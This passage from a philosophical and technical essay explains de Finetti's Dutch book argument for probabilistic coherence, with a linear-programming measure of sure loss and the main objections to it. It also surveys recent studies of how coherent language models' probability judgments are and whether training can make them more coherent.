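De Finetti extended the argument to conditional probabilities with a bet that the parties can call off. A bet on A given B returns 1 if both happen and nothing if B happens without A, and the buyer gets the price back if B does not happen. Let c be its price, b the price of a bet on B, and a the price of a bet on "A and B". Write 1 with a subscript for a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who buys the conditional bet, sells the bet on "A and B", and buys c units of the bet on B ends up with

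$$(1_{AB} - c\,1_B) - (1_{AB} - a) + c\,(1_B - b) = a - cb$$

The terms that depend on the outcome cancel, so unless a equals cb, the bookmaker can lock in a profit with these bets or their opposites. For example, an agent might give 0.5 to a fall in inflation, 0.9 to a rate cut given such a fall, and 0.5 to both happening. Coherence requires a probability of 0.45 for both happening, so the bookmaker's sure profit is 0.05. These bets are all placed at the same time, and bets spread over time need a separate argument.

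So far the argument has what Hájek calls a gaping loophole. If coherent prices were open to sure losses too, the threat of a loss would be no reason to be coherent. John Kemeny and Lehman independently closed the loophole in 1955 by proving the converse, that no finite combination of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss. If the prices come from one probability distribution, the price of each bet equals its average return, weighting each outcome by its probability. The average profit is therefore zero on each bet and on any finite combination of bets. A bookmaker who gained in every outcome would have a positive average profit, which is impossible.

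### Turning the theorem into a calculation

A tester seldom has a price for every event, and checking the rules one at a time is slow. Andrews and Sarkar reduce the check to one calculation. They list the events and the stated probabilities p, and then the finest outcomes that the events distinguish, which they call atoms. In the example of the two sizes of cut, the atoms are a quarter-point cut, a larger cut and no cut. A table M records which events happen in which atoms: its entry for event i and atom j is 1 if the event happens there and 0 if not. The bookmaker puts a stake b on each event, negative for a bet sold, and looks for the largest profit that even the worst atom would leave:

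$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j \;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The stakes may total at most 1, because without a limit the bookmaker could double any sure profit by doubling every bet. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising such sums within fixed limits, quickly finds the largest sure profit.

In one case, a language model gave probabilities for a share's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833, but it is 0.0334 higher. The bookmaker buys a third of a unit of each of the first two bets, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a unit of the last, for 0.2722. The later payments cancel, which leaves a profit of 0.0111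 per unit staked, whatever the return is.

The same figure measures how far the three numbers are from being coherent. Raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which are coherent apart from rounding. No smaller adjustment would work, because the three changes together have to close a gap of 0.0334, so at least one of them must be at least a third of that.

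This holds for any set of events. The profit in the worst atom is also the lowest average profit under any distribution over the atoms, because an average cannot fall below its smallest member. We can therefore picture a game in which the bookmaker picks the stakes and an opponent picks a distribution π. By the minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, the value is the same whichever player moves first. Let the opponent move first. The bookmaker then sees the gap between each stated probability and the probability under π, and does best to put the whole stake on the event with the widest gap, which is also the profit. The opponent picks π to make the widest gap as narrow as possible, so

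$$\ell(p) = \min_{\pi}\; \max_i \;\Big|\sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j - p_i\Big|$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any one probability. It is zero only if the stated probabilities are already coherent. This completes the proof of de Finetti's theorem for agents who have assigned probabilities to only some of the events.

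The calculation can find faults that checking the numbers in pairs would miss. Suppose the bank must cut, hold or raise, and a model gives 0.5 to "cut or hold", 0.5 to "hold or raise" and 0.5 to "cut or raise". Any two of these numbers are coherent together. But exactly two of the three events must happen, so buying a third of a unit of each bet costs 0.5 in total and always returns 0.67, for a sure profit of 0.17. The nearest coherent set gives 0.67 to each event.

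The result applies only to the list of questions asked. The model's 0.4000 and 0.3833 were coherent until its answer about the wider range was included. Adding events to a list can raise the sure profit but never lower it. For a fixed list, however, the test is complete. *Revealed Rationality* states that if a model passes, no further check of the same answers could show them to be incoherent.

### Whether a sure loss shows a fault in belief

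An agent can avoid a Dutch book by declining to bet. Hájek lists Henry Kyburg (1978) among the philosophers who have raised objections of this kind. Most people never meet a bookmaker who is trying to ruin them, and they could refuse the bets if they did. A language model seems even safer, since nobody could trade on the forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected. Even if betting were compulsory, the loss might show only imprudence. Hájek cites the philosopher David Christensen's comparison with a police force that tortures everyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability. Holding such beliefs would be foolish, but the torture would not show that anything was wrong with them.

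Hájek also pointed out, as Berkovitz recounts, that an agent with incoherent prices is open to a "Czech book", a set of bets that guarantees the agent a gain. The proof is the same as for a Dutch book, with buying and selling exchanged. The model that priced the three ranges would make 0.0111 per unit from a bookmaker who took the wrong side. This possible sure gain seems to count in favour of incoherence if the possible sure loss counts against it.

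Berkovitz replies that coherent agents can take the same gains. Someone with coherent opinions who was offered the Czech bookmaker's package would see that it was worth more than it cost, and would accept it. A slight change to the theorem also restores the asymmetry: an agent should be willing to accept bets at better than fair prices, as well as at fair ones. A person who gives 0.8 to a cut and 0.2 to no cut, and can buy bets on them for 0.7 and 0.1, is certain to gain 0.2 by buying both. Anyone can make sure gains from such bets, but only incoherent agents can suffer sure losses from bets they consider fair or better.

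That repair still leaves Kyburg's objection, but Ramsey's own essay contains a better answer. He wrote that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered, "which would be absurd". He introduces the bookmaker only afterwards, as an illustration. In the share example, a bet on the wider range pays what the two narrower bets pay together, yet the model values that same payoff at 0.8167 in one form and 0.7833 in the other. It still has both valuations if it refuses to bet. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Brad Armendt (1993) discusses the Dutch book as a piece of drama and calls the underlying fault "divided-mind inconsistency".

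On this reading, the argument assumes what philosophers call the package principle, that several bets together are worth the sum of their separate values. To someone stranded in town, two bets that each pay half a bus fare may be worth little separately but a lot together. Placing one bet can also change the prospects of another. Hájek imagines being confident both that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, while knowing that she hates him to bet on politics. Betting on Labour could then spoil his bet on her mood. People in these situations can value the package differently from the sum of its parts without being inconsistent.

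De Finetti knew that the package principle was strictly false, because people dislike risk. *Beyond finite additivity* (Howson, 2024) explains why de Finetti accepted it anyway. The proofs of the basic rules need at most three bets, and if the sums are small, money is worth nearly the same to a person whether or not the other bets pay. When a model bets for points, the principle holds by stipulation.

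### Infinitely many bets

The small-sums defence fails when a book needs infinitely many bets. Suppose someone draws one ticket from a lottery with a ticket for every whole number, and a person thinks every ticket is equally likely to be drawn. That person must price a one-dollar bet on each ticket at zero, because any positive price would add up to more than a dollar over enough tickets. A bookmaker can then take the bet on every ticket for nothing and be certain to collect a dollar.

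Mathematicians usually rule out the lottery by adopting countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinite lists of incompatible events. De Finetti refused to adopt it because he thought a formal axiom should not force people to favour some tickets over others. He defined coherence using only finite sets of bets, so the lottery is coherent by his definition even though a Dutch book of infinitely many bets can be made against it.

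The mathematician Lester Dubins found a consequence that is harder to accept. Suppose a number will appear on a screen, and you give probability ½ to each of two hypotheses about its source. Hypothesis A is that it comes from the infinite lottery. Hypothesis B is that it comes from a source that gives the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Whatever number appears, it had probability zero on A and a positive probability on B, so you will become certain of B when you apply Bayes' rule. You give B only ½ now, even though you know this will happen. De Finetti dismissed such results as surprises that people would get used to.

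In a posthumous paper, Howson judges this one a real inconsistency. To block it, he proposes a rule weaker than countable additivity: if every proposition in an infinite list has probability 1, then so does the proposition that they are all true. The rule also excludes the lottery, because "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on each have probability 1, but some ticket must win. He leaves open whether to adopt countable additivity in full. Testing a language model doesn't require settling that question, since a tester can only ask it finitely many things.

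### A forecast that another beats in every outcome

De Finetti's later argument doesn't need a bookmaker. He applied his quadratic penalty to a whole set of probabilities and called the set coherent if no other set would incur a smaller total penalty whatever happened. The person who gives 0.8 to a cut and 0.4 to no cut fails this test, because a forecast of 0.7 and 0.3 would incur a smaller total penalty whether or not there is a cut.

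| Forecast for cut and no cut | Penalty if the bank cuts | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

The second forecast is better by 0.02 in both cases, and a graph shows why. If we plot the number for a cut on one axis and the number for no cut on the other, the two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. Moving a forecast from a point off the line to the nearest point on it brings it closer to both ends. But coherence alone does not guarantee an improvement. The forecast of 0.67 and 0.33, which minimises the penalty this person expects, would incur a penalty of 0.22 if the bank cut.

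Conversely, a person with coherent degrees of belief expects the smallest penalty from reporting them, so no other report could do better in every outcome.

The philosopher James Joyce developed this into an argument about belief itself, in papers of 1998 and 2009 that Berkovitz discusses. Joyce treats degrees of belief as estimates of truth values, 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. For any incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set is more accurate however the facts turn out, and inaccuracy is a defect in a belief whether or not anyone bets on it. This answers Christensen's worry about the police, but the result depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose again that the bank must cut, hold or raise. A forecast of 0 for all three is incoherent, while one third for each is coherent. If we add up the distances from the truth, the incoherent forecast is more accurate in every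 outcome, with a total of 1 against 4/3. If we square the distances first, the coherent forecast is more accurate in every outcome, with a total of 2/3 against 1.

A defender of the accuracy argument must therefore justify using squared distance, or some other measure that gives the same verdict. One justification, that plain distance rewards misreporting and squared distance does not, already assumes that coherent opinions are the ones a good measure should protect. The argument also relies on adding up penalties across propositions, much as the package principle adds up bets. Moving to the nearest coherent set of numbers may also improve accuracy very little. For the model's three numbers about the share, it would reduce the total penalty by 0.0004.

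Berkovitz rejects Joyce's argument, mainly because he thinks it doesn't need the graded notion of accuracy. He also denies that de Finetti needed the argument. On Berkovitz's reading, de Finetti valued probabilities as instruments for coping with uncertainty. Someone who understands knowledge in terms of usefulness has no separate standard for judging a belief as knowledge, so a practical fault in the belief is also a fault in it as knowledge. This answers the charge against de Finetti if we accept his view of knowledge. People who separate usefulness from truth will find the accuracy argument more convincing, despite its assumptions, or Ramsey's point about valuing the same thing in two different ways.

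### Coherence for reasoners who cannot work everything out

All these arguments presuppose that somebody knows which outcomes are possible. A person who has not calculated the 2001st decimal of π may well give 0.1 to each of the ten digits. If the tester lists ten atoms, one for each digit, these probabilities are coherent. But only one digit is mathematically possible, so a tester who has calculated it and counts only mathematical possibilities will list a single atom. A bookmaker can then buy the bet on the correct digit from this person for 0.1 and gain 0.9 in the only possible outcome. By that standard, a person is coherent about mathematics only if they are already certain of every mathematical truth.

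Hájek accepts that the classical argument concerns ideal agents who know all of logic. He asks whether an ordinary person who gives different prices to two equivalent sentences is inconsistent or has merely failed to notice the equivalence. Andrews and Sarkar largely avoid this problem by asking about ranges of returns whose relations are easy to see. It would be harder to fault a model's prices if they differed between a theorem and an equivalent sentence that was hard to recognize as equivalent.

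In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a standard for reasoners with limited computing power. *Revealed Rationality* mentions it as a relative of de Finetti's condition. The reasoner assigns probabilities to logical and mathematical statements and revises them as it proves more. To meet the standard, it must not allow any efficiently computable trading strategy that risks only a limited sum to earn unlimited profits by betting against those probabilities. The reasoner may lose some money to such traders through mistakes about things it has not yet worked out, but it may not keep making a kind of mistake that an efficient program could detect and exploit for ever. For example, if certain decimal digits of π are too remote for any efficient program to predict, the reasoner can give each possible value a probability of 0.1 without leaving the traders anything to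 exploit.

This is a more reasonable ideal for any reasoner with finite computing power, but it cannot replace the linear programme as a test. It rules out only unlimited profits over unlimited time, so no finite list of answers could violate it. A tester with a finite list still has to choose the atoms and decide how much logic to expect of the model.

### Coherent but absurd opinions

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent is coherent. De Finetti's numerologist is also coherent. Hájek, quoted by Berkovitz, calls this a permissive epistemology that allows states of belief "that we would normally call crazy".

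Berkovitz defends de Finetti by distinguishing what probabilities are from how people should arrive at them. De Finetti thought that no fact about the world makes a probability correct, but that people should still reach their probabilities by rigorous inductive reasoning from all the information available. He advised them to consider every aspect of a problem, compare it with similar situations, and try to discover why others judge it differently. He warned against the laziness of picking a number carelessly because the choice is subjective, and of avoiding thought by "the mechanical application of some standardized procedure". He thought formal rules, including those of probability, could only support intuition, and he compared reason to a pole that keeps a plant from growing crooked but is not itself a plant.

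This clears de Finetti of recommending absurd opinions, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that he could not show such opinions to be mistaken. Berkovitz himself reports that de Finetti held coherence to be the only universal requirement on a probability, and the numerologist may sincerely claim to have considered everything carefully. A conscientious person can follow de Finetti's advice, but it provides no test beyond the linear programme. Applying it to a language model would require examining how the model arrived at its numbers, because one cannot tell from the numbers alone whether it considered the evidence.

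Coherence does not show whether a set of probabilities expresses anyone's beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar treat it as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs. A printed table of odds can be coherent too. For example, a table might give each face of a die a probability of 1/6, with the entries for "even", "more than four" and every other combination of faces calculated from these. All the entries come from one distribution, so nobody could make a Dutch book against the table. It would be just as coherent if the first face had 0.95 and the others 0.01 each, and the combinations were recalculated, but in neither case would the table believe anything about the die.

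## How coherent language models' probabilities are

Researchers had found language models breaking simple rules of probability before anyone applied the linear programme to them. For *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths asked four models, including GPT-4, about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a randomly chosen day in England in 2025. They asked separately for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

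Sums with as many plus signs as minus signs averaged close to zero, those with one extra plus sign averaged above zero, and those with two extra were about twice as far above it. People's answers show the same pattern, and a pull towards one half would explain it. Suppose that every report lies a fifth of the way from a coherent probability θ to one half, so that it equals 0.8θ + 0.1. In the sum above, the θ terms cancel and the constants leave 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1. Zhu and Griffiths favour a theory in which a person draws a few mental samples of an event and combines them with a prior expectation centred on one half. Larger models' sums were closer to zero, but none of the four models was coherent.

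A year earlier, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson had trained small models on an artificial language in which every sentence places one item before or after another. The training texts were consistent, but the models gave incoherent probabilities to new sentences. As the models trained further on texts they had generated, their probabilities gradually became more coherent. Betz and Richardson concluded that suitably trained models can hold rational degrees of belief.

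Paleka and colleagues (2025) applied such checks to forecasting. As *Revealed Rationality* recounts, they asked models for related forecasts, such as those for an event and its negation, and measured each violation by how much an adversary could improve the forecasts whatever the outcome. They found substantial violations even in models that reasoned at length, and the more consistent models made better forecasts. But because the study checked only some of the relations between forecasts, a model could pass every check and still be open to a Dutch book.

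### Fourteen questions about a share

Andrews and Sarkar ran the complete test on a small set of events. They took 50 trading dates from the second half of 2025 and two shares on each date, for a total of 100 cases. In each case they showed a model the share's last 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined in 16 ways. Leaving out "none of them" and "any of them" gives 14 events, and they asked about each one in a separate session.

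The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which Andrews and Sarkar also used for most of their further experiments. The profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against it averaged 0.002 per unit staked across 100 cases. This profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, so in the average case no probability would have had to change by more than about 0.2 percentage points. In 6 of the cases the profit was at least 0.01. Rounding could account for no more than 0.00005 of the profit.

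At the other extreme, Mistral Small 3.2 allowed an average profit of 0.199, so its answers were nearly as incoherent as those of a forecaster who answered 0.5 to all 14 questions. That forecaster would allow a profit of 0.25, because the probabilities of the four single ranges would add up to 2 and each would have to fall by 0.25 to bring the total to 1.

The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by coherence and by accuracy largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. More capable models may simply do better at both, so this correlation does not show that making a model more coherent would improve its forecasts. Some models' training data may also have included the actual returns, which would inflate their measured accuracy, although GPT-OSS-120B was released before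 the test period.

The test needs no outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could also ask about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The average profits were 0.007 to 0.008. Answers were also less coherent when the questions linked two shares or two days. Adding events to a list can raise the sure profit but not lower it, so they also compared lists of equal length. The lists with tighter logical links still gave the bookmaker a larger profit.

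The wording around the question had larger effects. GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when the prompt stated how often past returns had fallen in each range. It became much less coherent when the prompt told it to count the returns itself and start from the proportions. A news headline about the company also made it much less coherent. Irrelevant remarks from the user raised the profit up to tenfold. An expression of optimism and the remark that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70 per cent had the largest effects. Even a mention of morning coffee, or of a phone battery at 70 per cent, had some effect.

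Part of this may be reasonable within each session. If one user's gut feeling puts a rise at 70 per cent, and another user says the same about a fall, each has offered weak evidence for that outcome. A forecaster who gives each remark a little weight, without knowing about the other, will give two probabilities that add up to more than 1. The effect of the coffee can't be defended this way, because the coffee has no bearing on the share in any session.

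Random token sampling is not the main cause of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar asked the model every question five times, and 95 per cent of the answers were identical all five times, so averaging them reduced the incoherence only a little. When they asked all 14 questions in a single query, however, the incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would produce.

### One conversation or many

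In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared the two conditions directly, using questions about politics, technology and other public events. They tested whether models follow three rules: two wordings of the same event should get the same probability, the probabilities of an event and its complement should add up to 1, and an event that includes another should be at least as probable as the other. They wrote ten scenarios for each rule and gave them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 and an older model, Qwen 2.5.

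When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these pairs of answers:

| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan by the deadline? | 35% | Will China not do so? | 88% |
| Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbass by the deadline? | 60% | Will it control at least 75%? | 80% |
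| Will an India–Pakistan conflict cause at least 1,000 deaths? | 3% | Will its death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

Filbry and colleagues counted any violation as a failure, however small. In the scenarios about inclusion, they asked about six nested events, and one pair in the wrong order was enough to fail. Their rates therefore show how often the models were incoherent, but not by how much. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which was 0.2 percentage points from coherence, might fail often by this standard.

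Within one conversation, violations fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation, shared across conversations, to apply them to.

Coherent answers are also easier to give within a single conversation. A model that has already written "35 per cent" can subtract that figure from 100, whether or not it has an opinion about the second question. If Gemini did this with Taiwan, it would answer 35 and 65 when the positive question came first, and 88 and 12 when the negative one did. Both pairs are coherent, but the implied risk is 35 per cent in the first and 12 per cent in the second. A tester could check for this by reversing the order of the questions.

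### Complements and three-way choices

Models might fail on complements only because they handle the word "not" badly. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested this with claims that need no negation. They used three small open models as simulated agents, each of which revised a probability after seeing its neighbours' probabilities. They paired every request with a second version that replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability p with 1 − p. If a token had to be red or blue, for example, a request describing an agent as 30 per cent sure of red was paired with one describing it as 70 per cent sure of blue. The agent's two revised probabilities should then add up to 1.

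In 2,304 states from a running simulation, the probabilities given by the model Qwen3-4B added up to 1.18 on average instead of 1. In tests with opposites such as red and blue, all three models' probabilities also failed to add up to 1, and the errors were two to ten times as large as the changes produced by paraphrasing alone. Many individual pairs did add up to exactly 1, including 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs when the prompt included evidence about the outcome. Averaging 80 samples of each answer did not remove the remaining errors.

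The size and even the direction of the error can depend on how a tester obtains a model's probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 items with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In one set, for example, a passage supported a hypothesis, contradicted it, or did neither. They asked a general language model, Qwen3.8-27B, whether the label was X and whether it was not X. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but its token probabilities missed that total by 0.293 on average, and its stated percentages by 0.122. By the token probabilities, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. By the stated percentages, it rejected both in only 10 pairs and accepted both in 47. Since the same model leaned toward rejecting both under one procedure and accepting both under the other, at least part of the incoherence must come from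 the procedure.

Li and colleagues compared it with Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. The sum of Jev's answers to the paired questions differed from 1 by only 0.064, but this was about five times what the small variation between repeated answers could explain. When asked about the three labels one at a time, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 1.14.

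Some of Jev's errors closely fit the pull towards one half that would explain Zhu and Griffiths's results. Exactly one of three labels applies, so a coherent system must give "the label is X" an average probability of 1/3 and "the label is Y or Z" an average of 2/3. Jev's averages were 0.380 and 0.624. Moving 1/3 and 2/3 28 per cent of the way to one half would give 0.380 and 0.620. But Jev gave the equivalent statement "the label is not X" an average of 0.674, slightly above 2/3, so the wording must also matter.

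Asking all the questions about an item in one request almost eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence but made no difference to Jev's. Asking questions together helps only if the system uses one answer when producing the next, as a language model can.

### Coherence in a model's internal states

A model's answers might be incoherent because they poorly reflect a coherent internal state. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes to examine the internal states of 12 open models. For each statement about the location of a city, the use of a medicine or the meaning of a word, a probe gave three probabilities: that the statement was true, that it was false and that it was neither.

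They also probed conditional statements of the form "Given x, P". In the logic they adopted, such a statement is neither true nor false when x is false, much as de Finetti's conditional bet is called off when its condition fails. Coherence then requires that "Given x, P" is no more likely to be true than P, which is one of four such conditions. At most 0.21 per cent of the measured pairs satisfied all four exactly in any combination of model and subject.

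But the distance to the nearest coherent set was usually modest, with medians of 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. These figures are a kind of average change over nine probabilities, whereas Andrews and Sarkar measured the largest change to any one. With an average of 0.062, a single probability could change by up to 0.15.

It is also uncertain how much of this near-coherence comes from the model. Dies and colleagues trained the probes on statements they had already labelled, so some of it may come from the labels. They describe the numbers as estimates of a model's support for a statement, and they use coherence as a standard of comparison without claiming that the model literally has such probabilities.

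### A fair comparison with people

People fail these tests too. Support theory, a psychological account that Li and colleagues used for comparison, predicts that people's probabilities for a hypothesis and its complement will add up to about 1, but that their probabilities for three or more alternatives will add up to more than 1. Jev's errors roughly fit this pattern. The theory also predicts that people will find "Y or Z" more probable than "not X", even when the two mean the same thing, but Jev and Qwen3.8-27B both gave "not X" the higher probability. Models sometimes do at least as well as people. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a hypothesis and its complement added up to almost exactly 1.

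Nobody infers from such errors that people have no beliefs, so it would be unfair to infer from incoherence alone that a model has none. It matters more whether an observer can still predict one of the model's probabilities from the others. GPT-OSS-120B's answers to plain questions about shares were coherent enough for this. Making Mistral Small 3.2's answers coherent would have required changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average, so they were much less useful for prediction.

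To test a person the way a model is tested in separate sessions, a psychologist would have to ask the 14 questions on different days and make the person forget each answer before the next question. The person would probably be incoherent too, but partly because people's answers vary by chance. Zhu and Griffiths report that people give different probabilities for the same event when asked twice, even without new information. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gave the same answer when asked a question again, so its errors came mostly from how it treated different questions and much less from chance.

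Even with all these allowances, incoherence matters differently for people and models. People clearly have opinions, so an incoherent pair of probabilities shows a flaw in those opinions. But coherence among a language model's answers was supposed to be one reason for attributing opinions to it at all.

### Training models to be coherent

Successful pretraining may cause some incoherence across conversations. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves this for a simple case. Suppose half the training articles come from a columnist who always predicts a rate cut and half from one who always denies it. The first writes formally 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. A model that predicts the text perfectly will give the cut a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after a chatty one. A bookmaker who buys the bet from the model at 0.2 and sells it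 back at 0.8 gains 0.6 whether or not the rate is cut.

More text of the same kind would not help, since the model already predicts it perfectly. Dragonevskiy accepts that the model commits no fallacy, because style is evidence about the author in these articles. The problem arises when a user's choice of style is not evidence about the bank but the model's answer still depends on it.

Imel and Qi repair the numbers without changing the model by averaging each answer with one minus the answer to the opposite wording. Gemini gave 35 per cent for a blockade of Taiwan and 88 per cent against, so the repaired probability of a blockade is (0.35 + 0.12)/2, or 23.5 per cent, leaving 76.5 per cent against. For any fixed pair of answers, the repair cannot increase the quadratic penalty averaged over the two wordings, but it can still do worse than the better wording alone. When Imel and Qi fed repaired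 answers back into their simulation, the repair beat the better wording at the end for only one model in three.

*Revealed Rationality* proposes to change the model instead, by using the bookmaker's sure profit as a penalty in training. A developer would generate related questions, collect the model's answers, compute the profit and adjust the model's parameters to reduce it. The developer would include several descriptions of each event, so that disagreements between wordings added to the penalty, and could use a second model to search for questions that the first answers incoherently. The paper reports no experiments on this proposal, but it mentions that when other researchers rewarded a model only for good forecasts, its consistency also improved.

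Dragonevskiy tried a penalty of this kind on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In one group of runs, the model was trained only to answer factual questions. In another, it was also penalised by the profit a trader could make from its probabilities for pairs of opposite statements, or for one statement presented in two formats. On opposite statements, the typical profit was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 without it. But two of the four penalised runs achieved this by collapsing, meaning that the model either put every probability near one half or gave extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts.

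In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a quadratic penalty for errors on statements known to be true or false. Over ten runs, the typical profit on opposites fell from 0.282 with neither penalty to 0.0015 with both, and the models answered factual questions at least as accurately. The quadratic penalty alone reduced the profit on opposites to 0.118, so it accounts for part of the drop. It did not reduce disagreements between formats, which shrank only when the model was also penalized for the trader's profit.

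### Whether trained coherence is evidence of belief

Betz and Richardson considered systems in which a separate module forces a language model's answers to be consistent. They thought such systems could not help settle whether rational abilities arise from skill with language, because the designers had built the rationality in. The same point applies to Imel and Qi's repair. Its two outputs would add up to 1 even if the inputs were random numbers, so their coherence is not evidence about the model that supplied the inputs.

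Training is different because it changes the model itself. People also learn some of their coherence. A student who learns in a statistics course that the probabilities of an event and its complement must add up to 1 may correct a few of her opinions, and they are still her opinions afterward. So being the product of training does not count against a belief.

Rewarding a model for coherent answers makes the coherence test less informative. If a model gives coherent answers in separate sessions without such training, one natural explanation is that the same opinion lies behind them. Once developers have rewarded coherence directly, they should expect it whether or not the model has an opinion, and Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs show how easily a model can produce it. Dragonevskiy also found that an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model scored almost perfectly on some tests while giving answers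 near 0 or 1 to most questions. A model that always gives a probability of 1 to either a statement or its opposite, and 0 to the other, passes the test for complements however little it knows.

Coherence that the training did not directly reward is better evidence of belief. Dragonevskiy's models became more coherent about chains of comparisons, such as which of three mountains is highest, although the trader had never bet on such chains. A second model, trained in the same way, was tested on a Russian phrase for negation that its training had not included. The trader's typical profit was 0.005, compared with almost zero for the familiar phrase and 0.126 for a model trained without the penalty. The model had evidently learned more than how to respond to one phrase. But it may have learned only to make its probabilities for statements it recognises as opposites add up to 1, which it could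 do without the first probability reflecting any opinion.

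## Whether the numbers change with evidence as beliefs should

The printed table of odds for a die would stay coherent even if the die came up six a thousand times in a row. Anyone who had believed the table would by then have changed their mind. The personalist account has a rule for such changes, called conditionalisation. When you learn that B is true, and nothing else, your new degree of belief in A should be your earlier degree of belief in A given B:

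$$p_{\text{new}}(A) = p_{\text{old}}(A \mid B) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(B \mid A)\,p_{\text{old}}(A)}{p_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

The second equality is Bayes' rule. It combines the prior, which is the degree of belief in A before the evidence, with the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if A were true, to give the posterior. If an investor gives a rate cut a probability of 0.9 conditional on inflation falling, her degree of belief in the cut should be 0.9 when she learns that inflation has fallen.

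### Bets placed over time

The Dutch book theorem doesn't require the investor to do this, because it covers only the prices that an agent quotes at one time. Suppose that on Monday she prices a bet on a cut at 0.9, with the bet called off unless inflation falls. On Wednesday the figures show a fall, and she prices an ordinary bet on a cut at 0.7. Her prices can still be coherent on each day. Ramsey warned in 1926 that learning something can upset a person's other beliefs for psychological reasons, so their degree of belief in A given B may differ from the degree of belief they would have in A after learning B.

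David Lewis found an argument that links the two days. Paul Teller published it in 1973 and credited Lewis, as *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts. Suppose the investor gives a fall in inflation a probability of 0.5, and the bookmaker knows on Monday that she will move to 0.7 if inflation falls. That day he sells her the conditional bet for 0.9. He also charges her 0.1 for a bet that pays 0.2 if inflation falls.

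If inflation does not fall, she gets her 0.9 back and loses 0.1 on the small bet. If it does fall, she gains 0.1 on the small bet, and the bookmaker buys a bet on the cut from her at her new price of 0.7. If the bank then cuts, she owes 1 and is owed 1, so those payments cancel. She paid 0.9 and received 0.7, a loss of 0.2, which the gain on the small bet reduces to 0.1. She loses 0.1 whatever happens. In general, the sure loss is the gap between the two prices multiplied by the probability of the evidence, here 0.2 × 0.5.

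The argument depends on what the bookmaker knows on Monday. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person merely because she arrives at 0.7 after learning about inflation. She is certain to lose only if she follows a rule, fixed in advance, that leads her to 0.7, and someone who rethinks the question on Wednesday has no such rule. Some philosophers add that an investor who foresaw the whole sequence could refuse the bets on Monday.

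Arguments from bets made over time call for further caution because they also seem to support the Reflection Principle, which requires people to defer now to the beliefs they expect to have later. A man on his way to a party may expect that after drinking he will be sure he can drive home safely, but he shouldn't be sure of it now. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* discusses such counterexamples and rejects the philosopher Rachael Briggs's test for separating sound Dutch book arguments from unsound ones.

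Lewis's argument still shows a fault in the investor's plan. On Monday she regards 0.9 as the fair price for a bet on the cut if inflation falls, yet she plans to sell that bet for 0.7 if it does. Because she holds both valuations on Monday, she has the "divided mind" of the earlier Dutch books. The argument applies much less to a person who makes no plans.

A language model fits the argument better than most people do. Its weights stay the same during a conversation, so a bookmaker with a copy of the model could compute its token probabilities after any given text before anyone supplies that text.

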